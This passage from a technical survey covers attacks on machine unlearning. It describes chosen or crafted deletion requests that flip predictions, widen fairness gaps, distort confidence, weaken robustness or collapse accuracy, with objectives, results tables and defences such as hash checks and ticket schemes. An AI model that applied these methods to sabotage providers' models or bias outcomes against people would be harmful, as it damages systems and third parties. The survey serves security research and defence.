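Here θ_u(ω) is the model's parameters after the provider unlearns the chosen records, and L_adv is low when the model gives the target input the attacker's label. There are too many combinations of records to try them all, so the attacker lets each record's weight take any value between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights using the gradient, and then requests deletion of the records whose weights are at least 0.5.

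The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a set of 70,692 health survey responses. The random columns show how often deleting random records gave the attacker's label.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 4% | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Second-order | 6% | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 100% | 6% | 78% |
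| Amnesiac | 8% | 98% | 4% | 74% |
| SISA | 47% | 74% | 13% | 67% |

A bound that Zhao and colleagues prove helps to explain why one prediction is an easier target than overall accuracy. If the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount M, then deleting a forget set D_f from N records moves the best parameters by at most

(2L/M) · |D_f|/N

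where L limits how steep the loss can be. The largest possible shift is proportional to the share of data deleted. Deleting 1% of the data moves the parameters by at most 0.02·L/M, which may not affect most predictions but can push an input across a nearby decision boundary. The bound does not cover deep networks, whose loss is not convex.

The damage can spread to inputs that resemble the target. Zhao and colleagues tested the same deletion requests on the 50 test inputs most similar to one they had attacked successfully. The attack made the model mislabel all 50 on Diabetes with Unrolling SGD, and 85% on CIFAR-10 with Amnesiac. The attack was more effective when the training data contained fewer near-duplicates. This fits Cianfarani and Cohen's analysis, in which a record matters most when no copy of it remains.

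The attacker doesn't need to know the provider's network. When any wrong label counted as success, deletion requests chosen using a ResNet-18 succeeded 86% of the time against a VGG-16 and 75% of the time against a MobileNetV2. But the attacker must control the right records, which the experiments assume. Someone who can delete only their own data would have to hold many accounts or persuade other people to send requests.

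### Tampering with other people's requests

In the second attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker owns none of the data but can change users' requests to add, delete or modify records before they reach the provider. If a user asks to add a record, the attacker alters the record slightly. If a user asks to delete a record, the attacker turns the request into a modification, so the provider keeps a slightly altered copy of data that the user wanted removed.

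The attacker wants to bring the provider's model close to a chosen target model while tampering as rarely as possible. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning takes the current model and the incoming request as input and outputs whether and how to tamper. Over 300 requests, the attack steadily reduced the distance to the target model on a synthetic dataset, census records and handwritten digits. The distance did not shrink when the attacker left the requests alone or made random changes.

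An ordinary requester cannot carry out this attack, because it requires intercepting other people's messages. The provider could prevent it by confirming with each user what they asked for, but that would not stop an attacker who only chooses genuine deletions.

### Making a model less fair without making it less accurate

Deletions can hurt one group of people more than another. Zhao and colleagues gave an example with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Randomly deleting records of white defendants, the smaller group in their data, widened the gap in how the model treated black and white defendants.

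Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, turned this into a deliberate attack on models that predict students' results. The attacker chooses the forget set D_u to solve

maximise: L_fair(D∖D_u; θ_u) − λ · L_train(D∖D_u; θ_u)

where θ_u is the parameters after unlearning. L_fair grows as the model's scores differ more between men and women with the same real result. L_train is the ordinary training loss, and subtracting it stops the attacker from ruining the model's accuracy, which the provider might notice. The number λ sets the balance between the two. As in the attack on single predictions, each record gets a weight between 0 and 1 while the attacker searches.

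They measured unfairness by the equalised odds difference. Suppose the model predicts a pass for 80% of the women and 70% of the men who really pass, and for 20% of the women and 14% of the men who really fail. The differences between women and men are 10 and 6 points, and the measure is their average, 8 points.

The three datasets contained 21,562, 649 and 480 students. On the 649-student dataset, with logistic regression, chosen deletions raised the gap by a ratio of about 2.1, compared with less than 0.1 for random deletions. If the ratio is the increase divided by the original gap, as the figure for random deletions suggests, the gap roughly tripled. The original gap was small, though, so the tripled gap could still be modest. Accuracy after the attack was 90.05%, and Qian and colleagues report that their attacks generally preserved accuracy. Small datasets make the attack easier, because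 each student is a larger share of the data.

In a second version of the attack, the attacker asks the provider to unlearn part of a student's record and replace it with an edited version in which each feature changes by no more than a set limit. With a budget of 20% on the largest dataset, the ratio was about 2.0 for logistic regression. When the attacker prepared the edits on logistic regression but the provider used a neural network, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.2.

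Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, developed a certified method that could help against this attack. They train the model with a penalty for unequal scores between groups. This is essentially the quantity that Qian and colleagues' attacker tries to raise, so the provider would be training against the attack. Standard certified methods cannot remove a record's influence from this model, because the penalty compares records in pairs and each record's influence therefore depends on many others. Their update accounts for these connections. They tested random deletions and deletions from the minority or majority group, but not deletions optimised by an attacker, which would be a harder test.

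### Confidence and robustness

An attacker can also change the model's confidence without changing any predicted label. This matters if, for example, a hospital sends only uncertain cases to a doctor. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose genuine training images to delete so that the model became overconfident or underconfident about target images.

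To make the model underconfident, the attacker minimises the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two labels. The loss is zero once they are equal, so the attacker has no reason to change the label. A second term makes the target's probabilities resemble those of typical images in the same class, so that they look natural. The attacker then chooses records for which the unlearning update points in the direction that reduces this loss. Geiping and colleagues compared gradients in the same way to craft poison, but here the attacker only selects existing images.

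Qian and colleagues measured the harm by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident about a set of images but right about only 60% of them has an error of 0.30 on that set. On CIFAR-10, an attack combining overconfidence and underconfidence raised the error from 0.100 to 0.338, while random deletions left it at 0.100. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack raised the error from 0.204 to 0.431.

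Methods that correct a model's confidence after training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With isotonic regression, for example, the error on CIFAR-10 still rose from 0.096 to 0.206, though on ImageNet-100 it rose only from 0.157 to 0.190. The attack also worked against two defences meant for other attacks, adversarial training and training designed to resist poisoned data.

Deletions can also make a model easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake. Adversarial training protects a model by training it on such examples. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that deleting up to 10% of the training data at random noticeably weakened this protection. Their attack, AdvUA, deletes unmodified training images close to a target, favouring those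 in the direction an adversarial change would push it. This leaves the model with fewer examples where the attacker needs it to make a mistake.

The targets were images on which adversarial examples had failed against the original model. After 100 chosen deletions per target, adversarial examples succeeded about 88% of the time on CIFAR-10. Deleting random images or the 100 closest ones helped far less. Attacking one target requires deleting only 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training images, but each further target may need another 100 deletions. The attacker must also be able to alter the input later.

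AdvUA can also help an attacker who copies a model by querying it and training a substitute on the answers. In a test on a small dataset of iris flowers, the substitute's accuracy after 100 queries was 45% without deletions and 86% with them. With 400 queries, the advantage shrank to 6 percentage points.

### Why exact unlearning reproduces the harm

Exact unlearning, certificates and audits offer no protection, as with Di and colleagues' camouflage attack, because the retrained model is itself damaged. Here the damage comes from what the retain set lacks, and Cianfarani and Cohen's 62.7% accuracy came from retraining from scratch.

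SISA is an exact unlearning method, so the harm that remains under it doesn't come from errors in the unlearning. Zhao and colleagues' chosen deletions changed the target prediction in 74% of attempts on Diabetes and 67% on CIFAR-10, less than under most approximate methods. Random deletions changed it in 47% and 13% of attempts, probably because retraining a shard from a new random start is enough to change some predictions. Choosing the records therefore added 27 percentage points on Diabetes and 54 on CIFAR-10. AdvUA also worked with SISA, and adversarial examples succeeded about 66% of the time after 50 deletions per target.

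A provider facing the camouflage attack could search the remaining data for poison and remove it. This does not work against chosen deletions, because every remaining record is genuine. To repair the model, the provider has to replace the missing information with new data or change how it trains on the data it still has.

### When a mass deletion is a protest

In *Data Leverage* (2020), Vincent, Li and colleagues define a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that an organisation has less to train on. People covered by the GDPR or the California Consumer Privacy Act can strike by having their past data deleted. Organisers can also target a strike, for example by asking people to delete ratings of one film genre, so that recommendations for that genre get worse while the rest stay the same, or by recruiting heavy users, whose data has a disproportionate influence. Cianfarani and Cohen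 describe their work as a way to measure how effective such strikes could be in the worst case.

The organisers of a strike want the deletions to hurt the model, so their requests are hostile in this sense, but they are using a legal right over their own data to put pressure on a company that benefits from it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) argues for collective control of data partly because people who don't protect their own privacy can reveal information about others. A right to make collective decisions about data would include the right to withdraw it together.

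Strikes are hard to organise, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes free-riding as a long-standing obstacle to collective action. People who want a company to change benefit from a successful strike even if they don't join it, while those who join may lose their history or a useful service. In Cianfarani and Cohen's simple learning problem, one person who keeps a copy can undo a whole group's effort. Real networks lose accuracy more gradually, so a partial strike can still have some effect.

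Strikes differ from attacks most clearly in whose data the requesters delete and whether they are open about it. Strikers delete their own records and usually announce what they want, so the company can negotiate. An attacker who poses as many users, or tampers with their requests, exercises other people's rights without permission. Purpose matters too, since the same methods can increase or reduce bias. Cianfarani and Cohen note that coordinated deletions could remove harmful behaviour from a model.

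Harm to third parties is harder to judge. The students disadvantaged by Qian and colleagues' attack have no part in any dispute with the provider, and neither do the viewers who get worse film recommendations during a targeted strike. But a provider that refused requests because they damaged the model would mostly be refusing the people whose data the model depends on most.

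## What happens when the request names data the model was never trained on?

A requester who can submit altered or invented records can do far more damage than one limited to genuine records. Cianfarani and Cohen cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 62.7% by deleting 9,000 genuine images. In another experiment, a single step of gradient ascent on ten altered images cut a similar classifier's accuracy to about 7%.

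Research on unlearning almost always assumes that the forget set is part of the training set. Standard tests can't reveal problems with this assumption because researchers take the forget set from the training set. Guarantees of unlearning also depend on this assumption. For example, Guo and colleagues' certificate applies only to records in the training set, so it doesn't cover requests to delete other data.

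Whether the model was trained on the named record matters only for some deletion methods. A provider that retrains from scratch or uses SISA looks for the record in its dataset and removes it, so a request naming an invented record changes nothing. Gradient ascent and the influence-function update instead use the record itself to calculate a change to the parameters. If the provider uses the requester's copy of the record, the requester controls the input to that calculation.

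### How a crafted record moves the model

One step of gradient ascent on m submitted records changes the parameters θ to

θ′ = θ + η · (1/m) · Σ ∇_θ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

where ℓ is the loss and η is the step size. The provider sets η, but the requester supplies every image x_i and label y_i in the sum.

Honest requests usually produce a small gradient step, because the model already predicts its training records well. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to the score for a record's label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. For a training image with p = 0.99, the size is 0.01. If the requester alters the image until p falls to 0.2, the size rises to 0.8, which is 80 times as large. The gradient with respect to the model's weights also depends on the image's content, so the requester can influence the direction of the step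 as well as its size.

### Pushing images towards the decision boundary

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a cloud service that hosts a model for its developer. The service has a test set but no training data, so users upload the records they want it to unlearn. The attacker is one of these users and sees only the model's probability for each class.

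The attacker adds a small change δ to each image to bring it close to the decision boundary, where the model is about to switch to another label. To find δ, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f falls as the model moves towards another label and c balances the two aims. The attacker estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the probabilities. One version of the attack stops just before the label changes and the other just after. A person would struggle to see the difference between the altered images and the originals.

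Hu and colleagues tested a VGG network with a method that raises the loss on the submitted images while lowering it on random noise that replaces them. The submitted images were of airplanes for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and of apples for CIFAR-100. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images. The table shows overall test accuracy.

| Dataset | Images in request | Before | After honest request | Images just inside boundary | Images just across boundary |
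|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 79.8% | 79.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 79.8% | 78.7% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 51.1% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10 | 40 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| STL-10 | 200 | 56.6% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

Most of the accuracy loss is in the class named in the request. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 airplanes was 87.8% before unlearning and 81.7% after an honest request for 400 images. After the attack, it was about 29.5% with 400 images and about 2% with 2,000. A similar effect is hard to see in the overall figures for CIFAR-100 because apples are only one class in a hundred.

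The attacker can also influence which mistakes the model makes. When the attacker pushed 2,000 airplanes towards the "cat" region, the model labelled 378 test airplanes as cats, compared with 5 after an honest request.

The attack's effect depends on the network. Against a ResNet, a malicious request to delete 400 images lowered overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points more than an honest request did. A simpler attack, which blends each airplane image with a picture of a cat, lowered accuracy on cats by up to 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on the other two datasets.

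### Searching through the unlearning step

Hu and colleagues' attacker does not need to know how the provider unlearns. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, a different group from the one that designed UBA-Inf, studied an attacker who does. This attacker starts with genuine training images, keeps their labels and alters their pixels X to solve

maximise over X: g(X) = L_retain(U(θ, X))

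Here U(θ, X) is the model's parameters after the provider unlearns X, and L_retain is the loss on the retain set.

An attacker with full access can work backwards through the provider's update. For a single ascent step, the chain rule gives

∇_X g = η · [∇_X ∇_θ ℓ(θ; X)]ᵀ · ∇L_retain(θ′)

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that hurts the retained data most. The bracket describes how each pixel affects the provider's step. The attacker multiplies the two to find how to change each pixel so that the provider's step does more harm. On CIFAR-10, a thousand rounds of this search took a little over a minute on one graphics processor.

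An attacker who can only observe the loss estimates the gradient with random noise Δ:

∇g ≈ ½ · [g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)] · Δ

If adding the noise does more damage than subtracting it, the search moves in the direction of the noise. But damage is measured as the loss after a trial unlearning, so a thousand rounds need at least two thousand trial updates from the same starting model. A real service is unlikely to allow that. A more realistic attacker would craft the images on their own model and send them to the provider, which Huang and colleagues also tested.

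The attacks targeted a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet. The provider handled each request with a single step of gradient ascent. After honest requests, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 98% to 99% of the retain set and 87% to 88% of test images correctly. The table shows how many more percentage points of retain-set accuracy the model lost after a crafted request than after an honest one of the same size. Each figure is an average over five sets of images.

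| Images in request | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, loss values only | CIFAR-10, crafted on another model | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, loss values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 48.4 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

In the worst cases, the attacker with full access cut test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the update pushed the model away from the right answers. The attacker who saw only loss values was less effective with larger requests, probably because there were more pixels to search. The paper also reports that this attacker cut CIFAR-10 test accuracy to 8.5%, but the largest drop in its detailed results is 38 points, which would leave about half the test images correctly classified.

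These figures favour the attacker because they come from the most damaging of the many attack settings Huang and colleagues tried. A provider that tested the updated model would notice such a collapse at once and could restore the previous version. A targeted variant is harder to notice because it damages one class and lowers accuracy on the others by less than 10 points.

Adding a term that protects the retain set did not help. The largest drops were still 89 to 97 points with gradient difference or with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. This is probably because the provider took only one step. Before that step the model still gives its original answers, so the penalty has nothing to correct. The attacker also did not need to know which of the three methods the provider used.

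The attack works without real training images. A request to delete ten images of random pixels lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by up to 67 points, although a provider could easily spot such images.

### Turning a linear model against its own data

Huang and colleagues also proved that a crafted request can make a simple model misclassify its entire retain set, even when the unlearning method is exact for genuine requests. The model is a list of weights h that labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of ⟨h, x⟩, the sum of the products of their coordinates. Inputs are random, with a length of about 1, and have more than n² coordinates, where n is the number of examples, so any two inputs are almost at right angles.

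Training adds up the examples multiplied by their labels:

ĥ = Σ y_i x_i

For any training example, y·⟨ĥ, x⟩ is close to 1, because the example contributes about 1 and the others contribute almost nothing. The model therefore classifies all its training data correctly. To unlearn the forget set, the provider subtracts y·x for each example in it, which leaves exactly the model that training on the retain set would have produced.

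The attacker shifts each of m forget examples by a distance ε along the model's own weights:

x′ = x + ε · y · ĥ/‖ĥ‖

Since y·y = 1, the label cancels and every altered example adds the same extra piece, ε·ĥ/‖ĥ‖, to what the provider subtracts. The result is

h̃ = (1 − ε·m/‖ĥ‖) · ĥ − Σ_forget y·x

For a retained example, the last sum contributes almost nothing, so only the bracket matters. Once ε·m exceeds ‖ĥ‖, which is about √n, the bracket is negative and the model gets every retained example wrong. With 10,000 training examples, ‖ĥ‖ is about 100. If the attacker moves 600 examples by 0.25 each, the bracket is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5.

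The attacker needs to know ĥ and the 600 examples but not the other 9,400. The proof only partly explains the neural network results, though. In the linear model, the shifts add up, so the attacker needs many examples, whereas the provider in the experiments averaged the gradients and ten images were often enough. Huang and colleagues suspect that small pixel changes cause much larger changes in a neural network's gradients. The linear model also has too little data to classify new inputs well.

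### Six ways to check a submitted image

A provider could compare each submitted image with the training images, or with stored summaries of them, and reject it if the difference is too large. Huang and colleagues tested six such checks.

| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Average hash | Which parts of a tiny grey copy are brighter than its average |
| Difference hash | Which parts of a tiny grey copy are brighter than their neighbours |
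| Perceptual hash | Broad patterns of light and dark |
| Wavelet hash | Similar broad patterns, found with a different calculation |
| LPIPS | Features that a neural network computes from each image |
| Pixel distance | Every pixel value, which requires a stored copy |

An honest requester's copy may differ slightly from the provider's, for example because an app compressed the photo again. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues saved the original images as JPEGs at several quality levels. They scored each check by the chance that it finds a larger difference for a malicious image than for an honest copy, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

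When the attacker could alter 100 CIFAR images without limit, most checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker limited the total change, which weakened the attack only slightly, most scored well below 0.5. A score of 0.3 would mean that the malicious image is closer to the original than an honest person's compressed copy in 70% of comparisons. Any threshold strict enough to stop the attack would then reject the honest copies too. LPIPS did very well against unlimited changes but was the worst of the six checks against limited ones.

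The four image hashes are poorly suited to this job because they are designed to recognise a picture even after small changes like those the attack makes.

### When exact matching works

Changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different cryptographic hash. Jasiorski and colleagues note that hash checks would stop the attack in *Unlearn and Burn*, and these checks would also stop Hu and colleagues' altered images. The hash must cover the label as well as the image, because a requester could otherwise enlarge the gradient by attaching a wrong label to a genuine image.

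Fingerprints made with a common type of hash are 32 bytes each, so those for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 1.6 megabytes, about 1% of the space the images take. The developer can give the service the hashes without handing over the data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) goes further by proposing a protocol in which the provider commits to hashes of the training records and the unlearned records, then proves that it carried out each update correctly.

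Requiring an exact match with the training data makes deletion harder for honest requesters, who may no longer have an identical copy. The same problem arises with text, and *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) studies requests whose text is incomplete, rewritten or watermarked.

A provider that keeps its training records can avoid unlearning data the model was never trained on. It can use the submitted image only to find the closest stored one, then unlearn the stored one, so the requester's pixels never enter the update. It could also let users pick from a list of the records they contributed, which would prevent them from deleting someone else's similar image.

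The requester can still choose which records to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each with gradient ascent. The model misclassified 3.8% of the retain set after unlearning a normal set, but 30.9% after unlearning the worst one. Under exact unlearning, the choice of images made much less difference.

### Images designed for deletion

An attacker can also pass an exact check by contributing records chosen for the attack before training and later requesting their deletion. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, built such an attack from images that help the model during training and, unlike camouflage, do not hide poisoned data.

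The attacker condenses many images into a few by solving

minimise over M: average over φ of ‖ mean of φ(x) over T − mean of φ(m) over M ‖²

T is the set of images the attacker knows, M is the small set to create, and φ is a neural network with random parameters that turns an image into a list of features. The images in M have the same average features as those in T, which is much larger.

In the main experiments, the attacker planted 100 condensed images, 0.2% of the training data, and later had them deleted. The table gives a ResNet-18's test accuracy after the provider unlearned either ordinary images or the condensed ones. Before unlearning, accuracy was 89.52% on CIFAR-10 and 64.38% on CIFAR-100.

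| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, condensed | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 86.01% | 10.25% | 47.38% | 3.17% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.39% | 69.79% | 63.41% | 41.76% |
| First-order | 89.30% | 67.36% | 63.01% | 35.62% |
| Second-order | 89.58% | 57.51% | 64.32% | 42.86% |

These results assume that a dishonest developer showed the attacker all the training data. When the attacker had only 2% of the CIFAR-10 data, the attack still cut accuracy to 75–78% under the three gradient-based methods. An attacker with none of the provider's data condensed ordinary handwritten digits to attack a model trained on coloured ones. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 69–75% under the same three methods.

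The damage comes from approximate updates that remove too much. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the information that the model loses with the condensed images, but their control experiment suggests otherwise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without any condensed images reached 89.72% accuracy, slightly better than the network trained with them. The original data already contained the information in the condensed images, so a provider that retrained from scratch would lose no accuracy.

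Poison detectors are little help against condensed images, because these images aren't poison. On CIFAR-10, five detectors missed every condensed image but caught all the images from a standard patch backdoor. Ma and colleagues suggest flagging records that are unusually hard to unlearn and testing the model's accuracy after each update.

### What it costs to keep the records

The service in Hu and colleagues' scenario does not have its training data, because keeping it takes storage and creates a privacy risk. But without that data, providers cannot correctly unlearn data from many models. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies providers that have only the model and the forget set when a request arrives.

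One example is a model that stores a single threshold, the leftmost point with a positive label. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9 and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the threshold 3. If someone deletes the point at 3, the correct new threshold is 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A provider that has kept only the threshold has the same model and receives the same request in both cases, so it cannot know which answer is right.

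Radić and colleagues prove that the information such a model must store grows in proportion to the number of deletions it must support. For hard-margin support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, they show that no provider in this position can give a fixed guarantee for all datasets, even for one deletion, without making its model useless. A service without the training data therefore has trouble both carrying out honest requests and checking hostile ones.

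Some methods store less. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) describes exact unlearning for linear classifiers that keeps only a small core of the dataset, but supporting more deletions from that core lowers accuracy. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes methods in which contributors store the information instead. Each contributor receives a small "ticket" and returns it with the deletion request.

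One version arranges the examples as the leaves of a binary tree. Each contributor's ticket contains a summary of every branch that splits off along the path from the root to their leaf, so together the summaries cover everyone else's data. For the threshold model, a summary is the leftmost positive point in that branch. With 1,024 contributors, each ticket needs only ten summaries. When several people leave, the provider combines the summaries that cover none of their data.

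The scheme by Ghazi and colleagues works for simple models and a single round of deletions. It also brings back the original problem, because the provider calculates the new model from numbers in a ticket that the requester submits. The provider would have to sign each ticket to detect changes to it.

### Newer ways to limit the requester's influence

Several recent methods need less from the requester. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) separates methods that need direct access to the forget set from those that don't. If a method never computes anything from the submitted records, an invented record cannot steer the update. For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) requires only a name from the requester and has the provider work out what to remove, partly because text supplied by users is hard to vet.

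Other work tries to limit or repair the damage. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) measures over-unlearning near the decision boundary, where Hu and colleagues' attacker places the images. It also proposes a remedy that doesn't need the retain set. In federated learning, *FedMUA* (2025) describes a defense that shrinks unusually large updates, which would also weaken an attack that relies on large gradients.

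Jasiorski and colleagues propose "healing", in which the provider sets aside some genuine examples before training and, after each deletion, trains the model on the spare example most similar to the deleted one. This could replace useful knowledge lost through genuine deletions, but a few spare images are unlikely to repair a model after an unlearning step like those in *Unlearn and Burn*. Restoring the saved model and rejecting the request would be simpler, if the provider can tell which request caused the damage.

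## Why do guarantees proven for fixed requests fail when requests respond to the model?

A requester can make a proven guarantee false even without planting data or naming fake records. Many proofs of unlearning assume that people decide what to delete without knowing anything about the random choices the provider made in training. That assumption fails once requesters look at the published model first. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to study such requests explicitly. In its example, which involves no attacker, security researchers publish a method that identifies some of the people in the training data, and those people then ask for deletion.

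### Adaptive requesters and the promise made to them

Gupta and colleagues describe a requester as a rule that picks the next request from everything that has happened so far:

u_t = Req(ψ_0, u_1, ψ_1, …, u_{t−1}, ψ_{t−1})

Here u_t is the request in round t, and ψ_t is whatever the provider publishes after that round, such as the model's parameters or its predictions. An adaptive requester uses the published material to choose requests, while a non-adaptive requester could have written down the whole list before training began. Cianfarani and Cohen also call a requester non-adaptive if the requester looks at the first model and then fixes the list. The difference matters because one look at the first model is enough for every attack on SISA described below.

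Gupta and colleagues then define what unlearning should guarantee against any requester. Let D_t be the data left after t requests, s_t the information the provider has saved by then, A the training algorithm and M the unlearning method. M is an (α, β, γ)-unlearning algorithm if, for every starting dataset, every requester and every round t, the following holds with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests:

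P[M(D_{t−1}, u_t, s_{t−1}) ∈ E | u_1, …, u_t] ≤ e^α · P[A(D_t) ∈ E] + β, for every set E of possible models

The parameters α and β correspond to ε and δ in certified removal. The new parameter γ allows the guarantee to fail for a few unlucky sequences of requests. The inequality is one-sided because nobody is harmed if an observer becomes more confident that the provider retrained. E also covers every model the provider holds, including private ones. The method is exact when all three parameters are zero.

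### Twenty points in two shards

A small example shows how SISA, an exact method, loses its guarantee. Suppose a provider assigns each of 20 points to one of two shards by flipping a coin, and 10 happen to land in each. The provider publishes both models, and a requester can tell from them which points each was trained on. The requester then asks the provider to delete every point in shard one.

SISA handles these requests as designed. It retrains the first model on fewer and fewer points until none are left, and it never touches the second model. All 10 remaining points are in shard two. A provider that retrained from scratch would flip a new coin for each of them, and all 10 would land in shard two with probability

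(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

After the attack, this arrangement is certain, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^α/1,024 + β. If β is zero, α must be at least ln 1,024, or about 6.9. If 1,000 points were left instead of 10, α would have to be at least 693.

The same algorithm and the same deletions would have satisfied the guarantee if the requester had chosen the 10 points before training. The list would then have carried no information about the coin flips for the other 10 points, so those flips would still have been fair.

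Anyone who sees an empty shard beside a full one has nearly conclusive evidence that people had their data deleted and that the provider did not retrain. If they also know the requester's rule, they learn which shard each deleted point was in.

### Published predictions are enough

Gupta and colleagues proved that publishing only the result of the vote doesn't restore the guarantee. In their counterexample, each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for any point it was trained on and a blank for any other. The dataset contains two copies of every point, the provider uses three shards, and the ensemble gives the most common of the three answers.

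If the two copies of a point land in different shards, two of the three models return the label, so the ensemble is right. If they land in the same shard, two models return a blank, so the ensemble is wrong. The copies land in different shards with probability 2/3, so the ensemble labels about two thirds of the training points correctly. The requester deletes every point that the ensemble labels correctly.

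With 300 distinct points, about 100 pairs remain, and the ensemble gets all of them wrong. A retrained ensemble would again get about two thirds right. The probability that a fresh random split would put both copies in the same shard for all 100 pairs is (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁸. This probability shrinks as the dataset grows, so no value of α makes SISA satisfy the definition for this model if β and γ are below 1/4.

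Real datasets rarely contain exact duplicates, so Gupta and colleagues also tried a model that returns the label of the nearest training point within a set distance. They trained it on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, again with three shards, and it reached about 91.2% test accuracy. The requester deleted randomly chosen points that the ensemble had labelled correctly. After 200 or more deletions, the accuracy on the remaining points differed detectably from that of a retrained ensemble. The researchers used the accuracy cutoff that best separated the two ensembles, which somewhat favors the attack.

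### Guessing the shard from a network's confidence

The main experiments used ordinary neural networks and published all the shard models. A network tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on, so the requester guesses that each training image belongs to the shard whose model is most confident of the correct label. The requester then deletes every image that seems to belong to the first half of the shards, which removes about half the data.

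Gupta and colleagues then checked, in 300 trials for each setting, whether the models of the targeted shards were less accurate, on average, than the others. After full retraining, the targeted models would be less accurate half the time, because nothing distinguishes one shard from another. They also repeated the attack with noise added to the gradients during training, which hides whether an image was in a given shard. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the targeted models were less accurate, and the ensemble's test accuracy after the deletions. The noise columns show the highest noise level in each setting.

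| Dataset | Shards | Shard guessed correctly | Targeted models worse | Same, with noise | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% | 89–95% | 49–60% | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% | 95–99% | 49–61% | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 24.8% | 82–90% | 48–59% | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 59.7% | 98–100% | 50–61% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
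| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% | 85–92% | 49–61% | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% | 93–98% | 50–61% | 96.2% | 94.9% |

The guesses don't have to be very accurate. On MNIST with two shards, the requester picked the right shard 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each shard held 6,000 images, so if the guesses were split evenly between the shards, the targeted shard lost about 3,240 images and the other lost about 2,760. That small difference in remaining data made the targeted model worse than the other in more than nine trials out of ten.

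These results disprove exact unlearning under adaptive requests, but they are much weaker than the lookup-table result. A retrained ensemble would show the same pattern half the time, so even an attack that always worked could only rule out values of α below ln 2 (about 0.69) when β and γ are zero.

With the noise added, the attack did not clearly succeed, since all six intervals included 50%. However, they were centred on 53% to 55%, so more trials might have found a weak effect, and a cleverer requester might do better. Gupta and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but the number of errors more than tripled on MNIST with six shards.

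### Hiding the provider's coin flips

Gupta and colleagues also proved a general way to extend old guarantees to adaptive requesters. Suppose a method is an (α, β, γ)-unlearning algorithm for non-adaptive requests. Suppose also that everything the provider publishes is (ε, δ)-differentially private in the algorithm's random bits, with ε at most 1/2 and δ smaller than ε. Then the method is an (α′, β′, γ′)-unlearning algorithm against adaptive requesters, where

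α′ = α + ε′
β′ = β · e^ε′ + √δ′
γ′ = γ + √δ′

The extra terms depend on m, the number of independent random draws. In a SISA-like system, m is the number of shards. ε′ is of the order of ε²m + m√(δ/ε), and δ′ is e^(−ε²m) plus a term of the order of m√(δ/ε).

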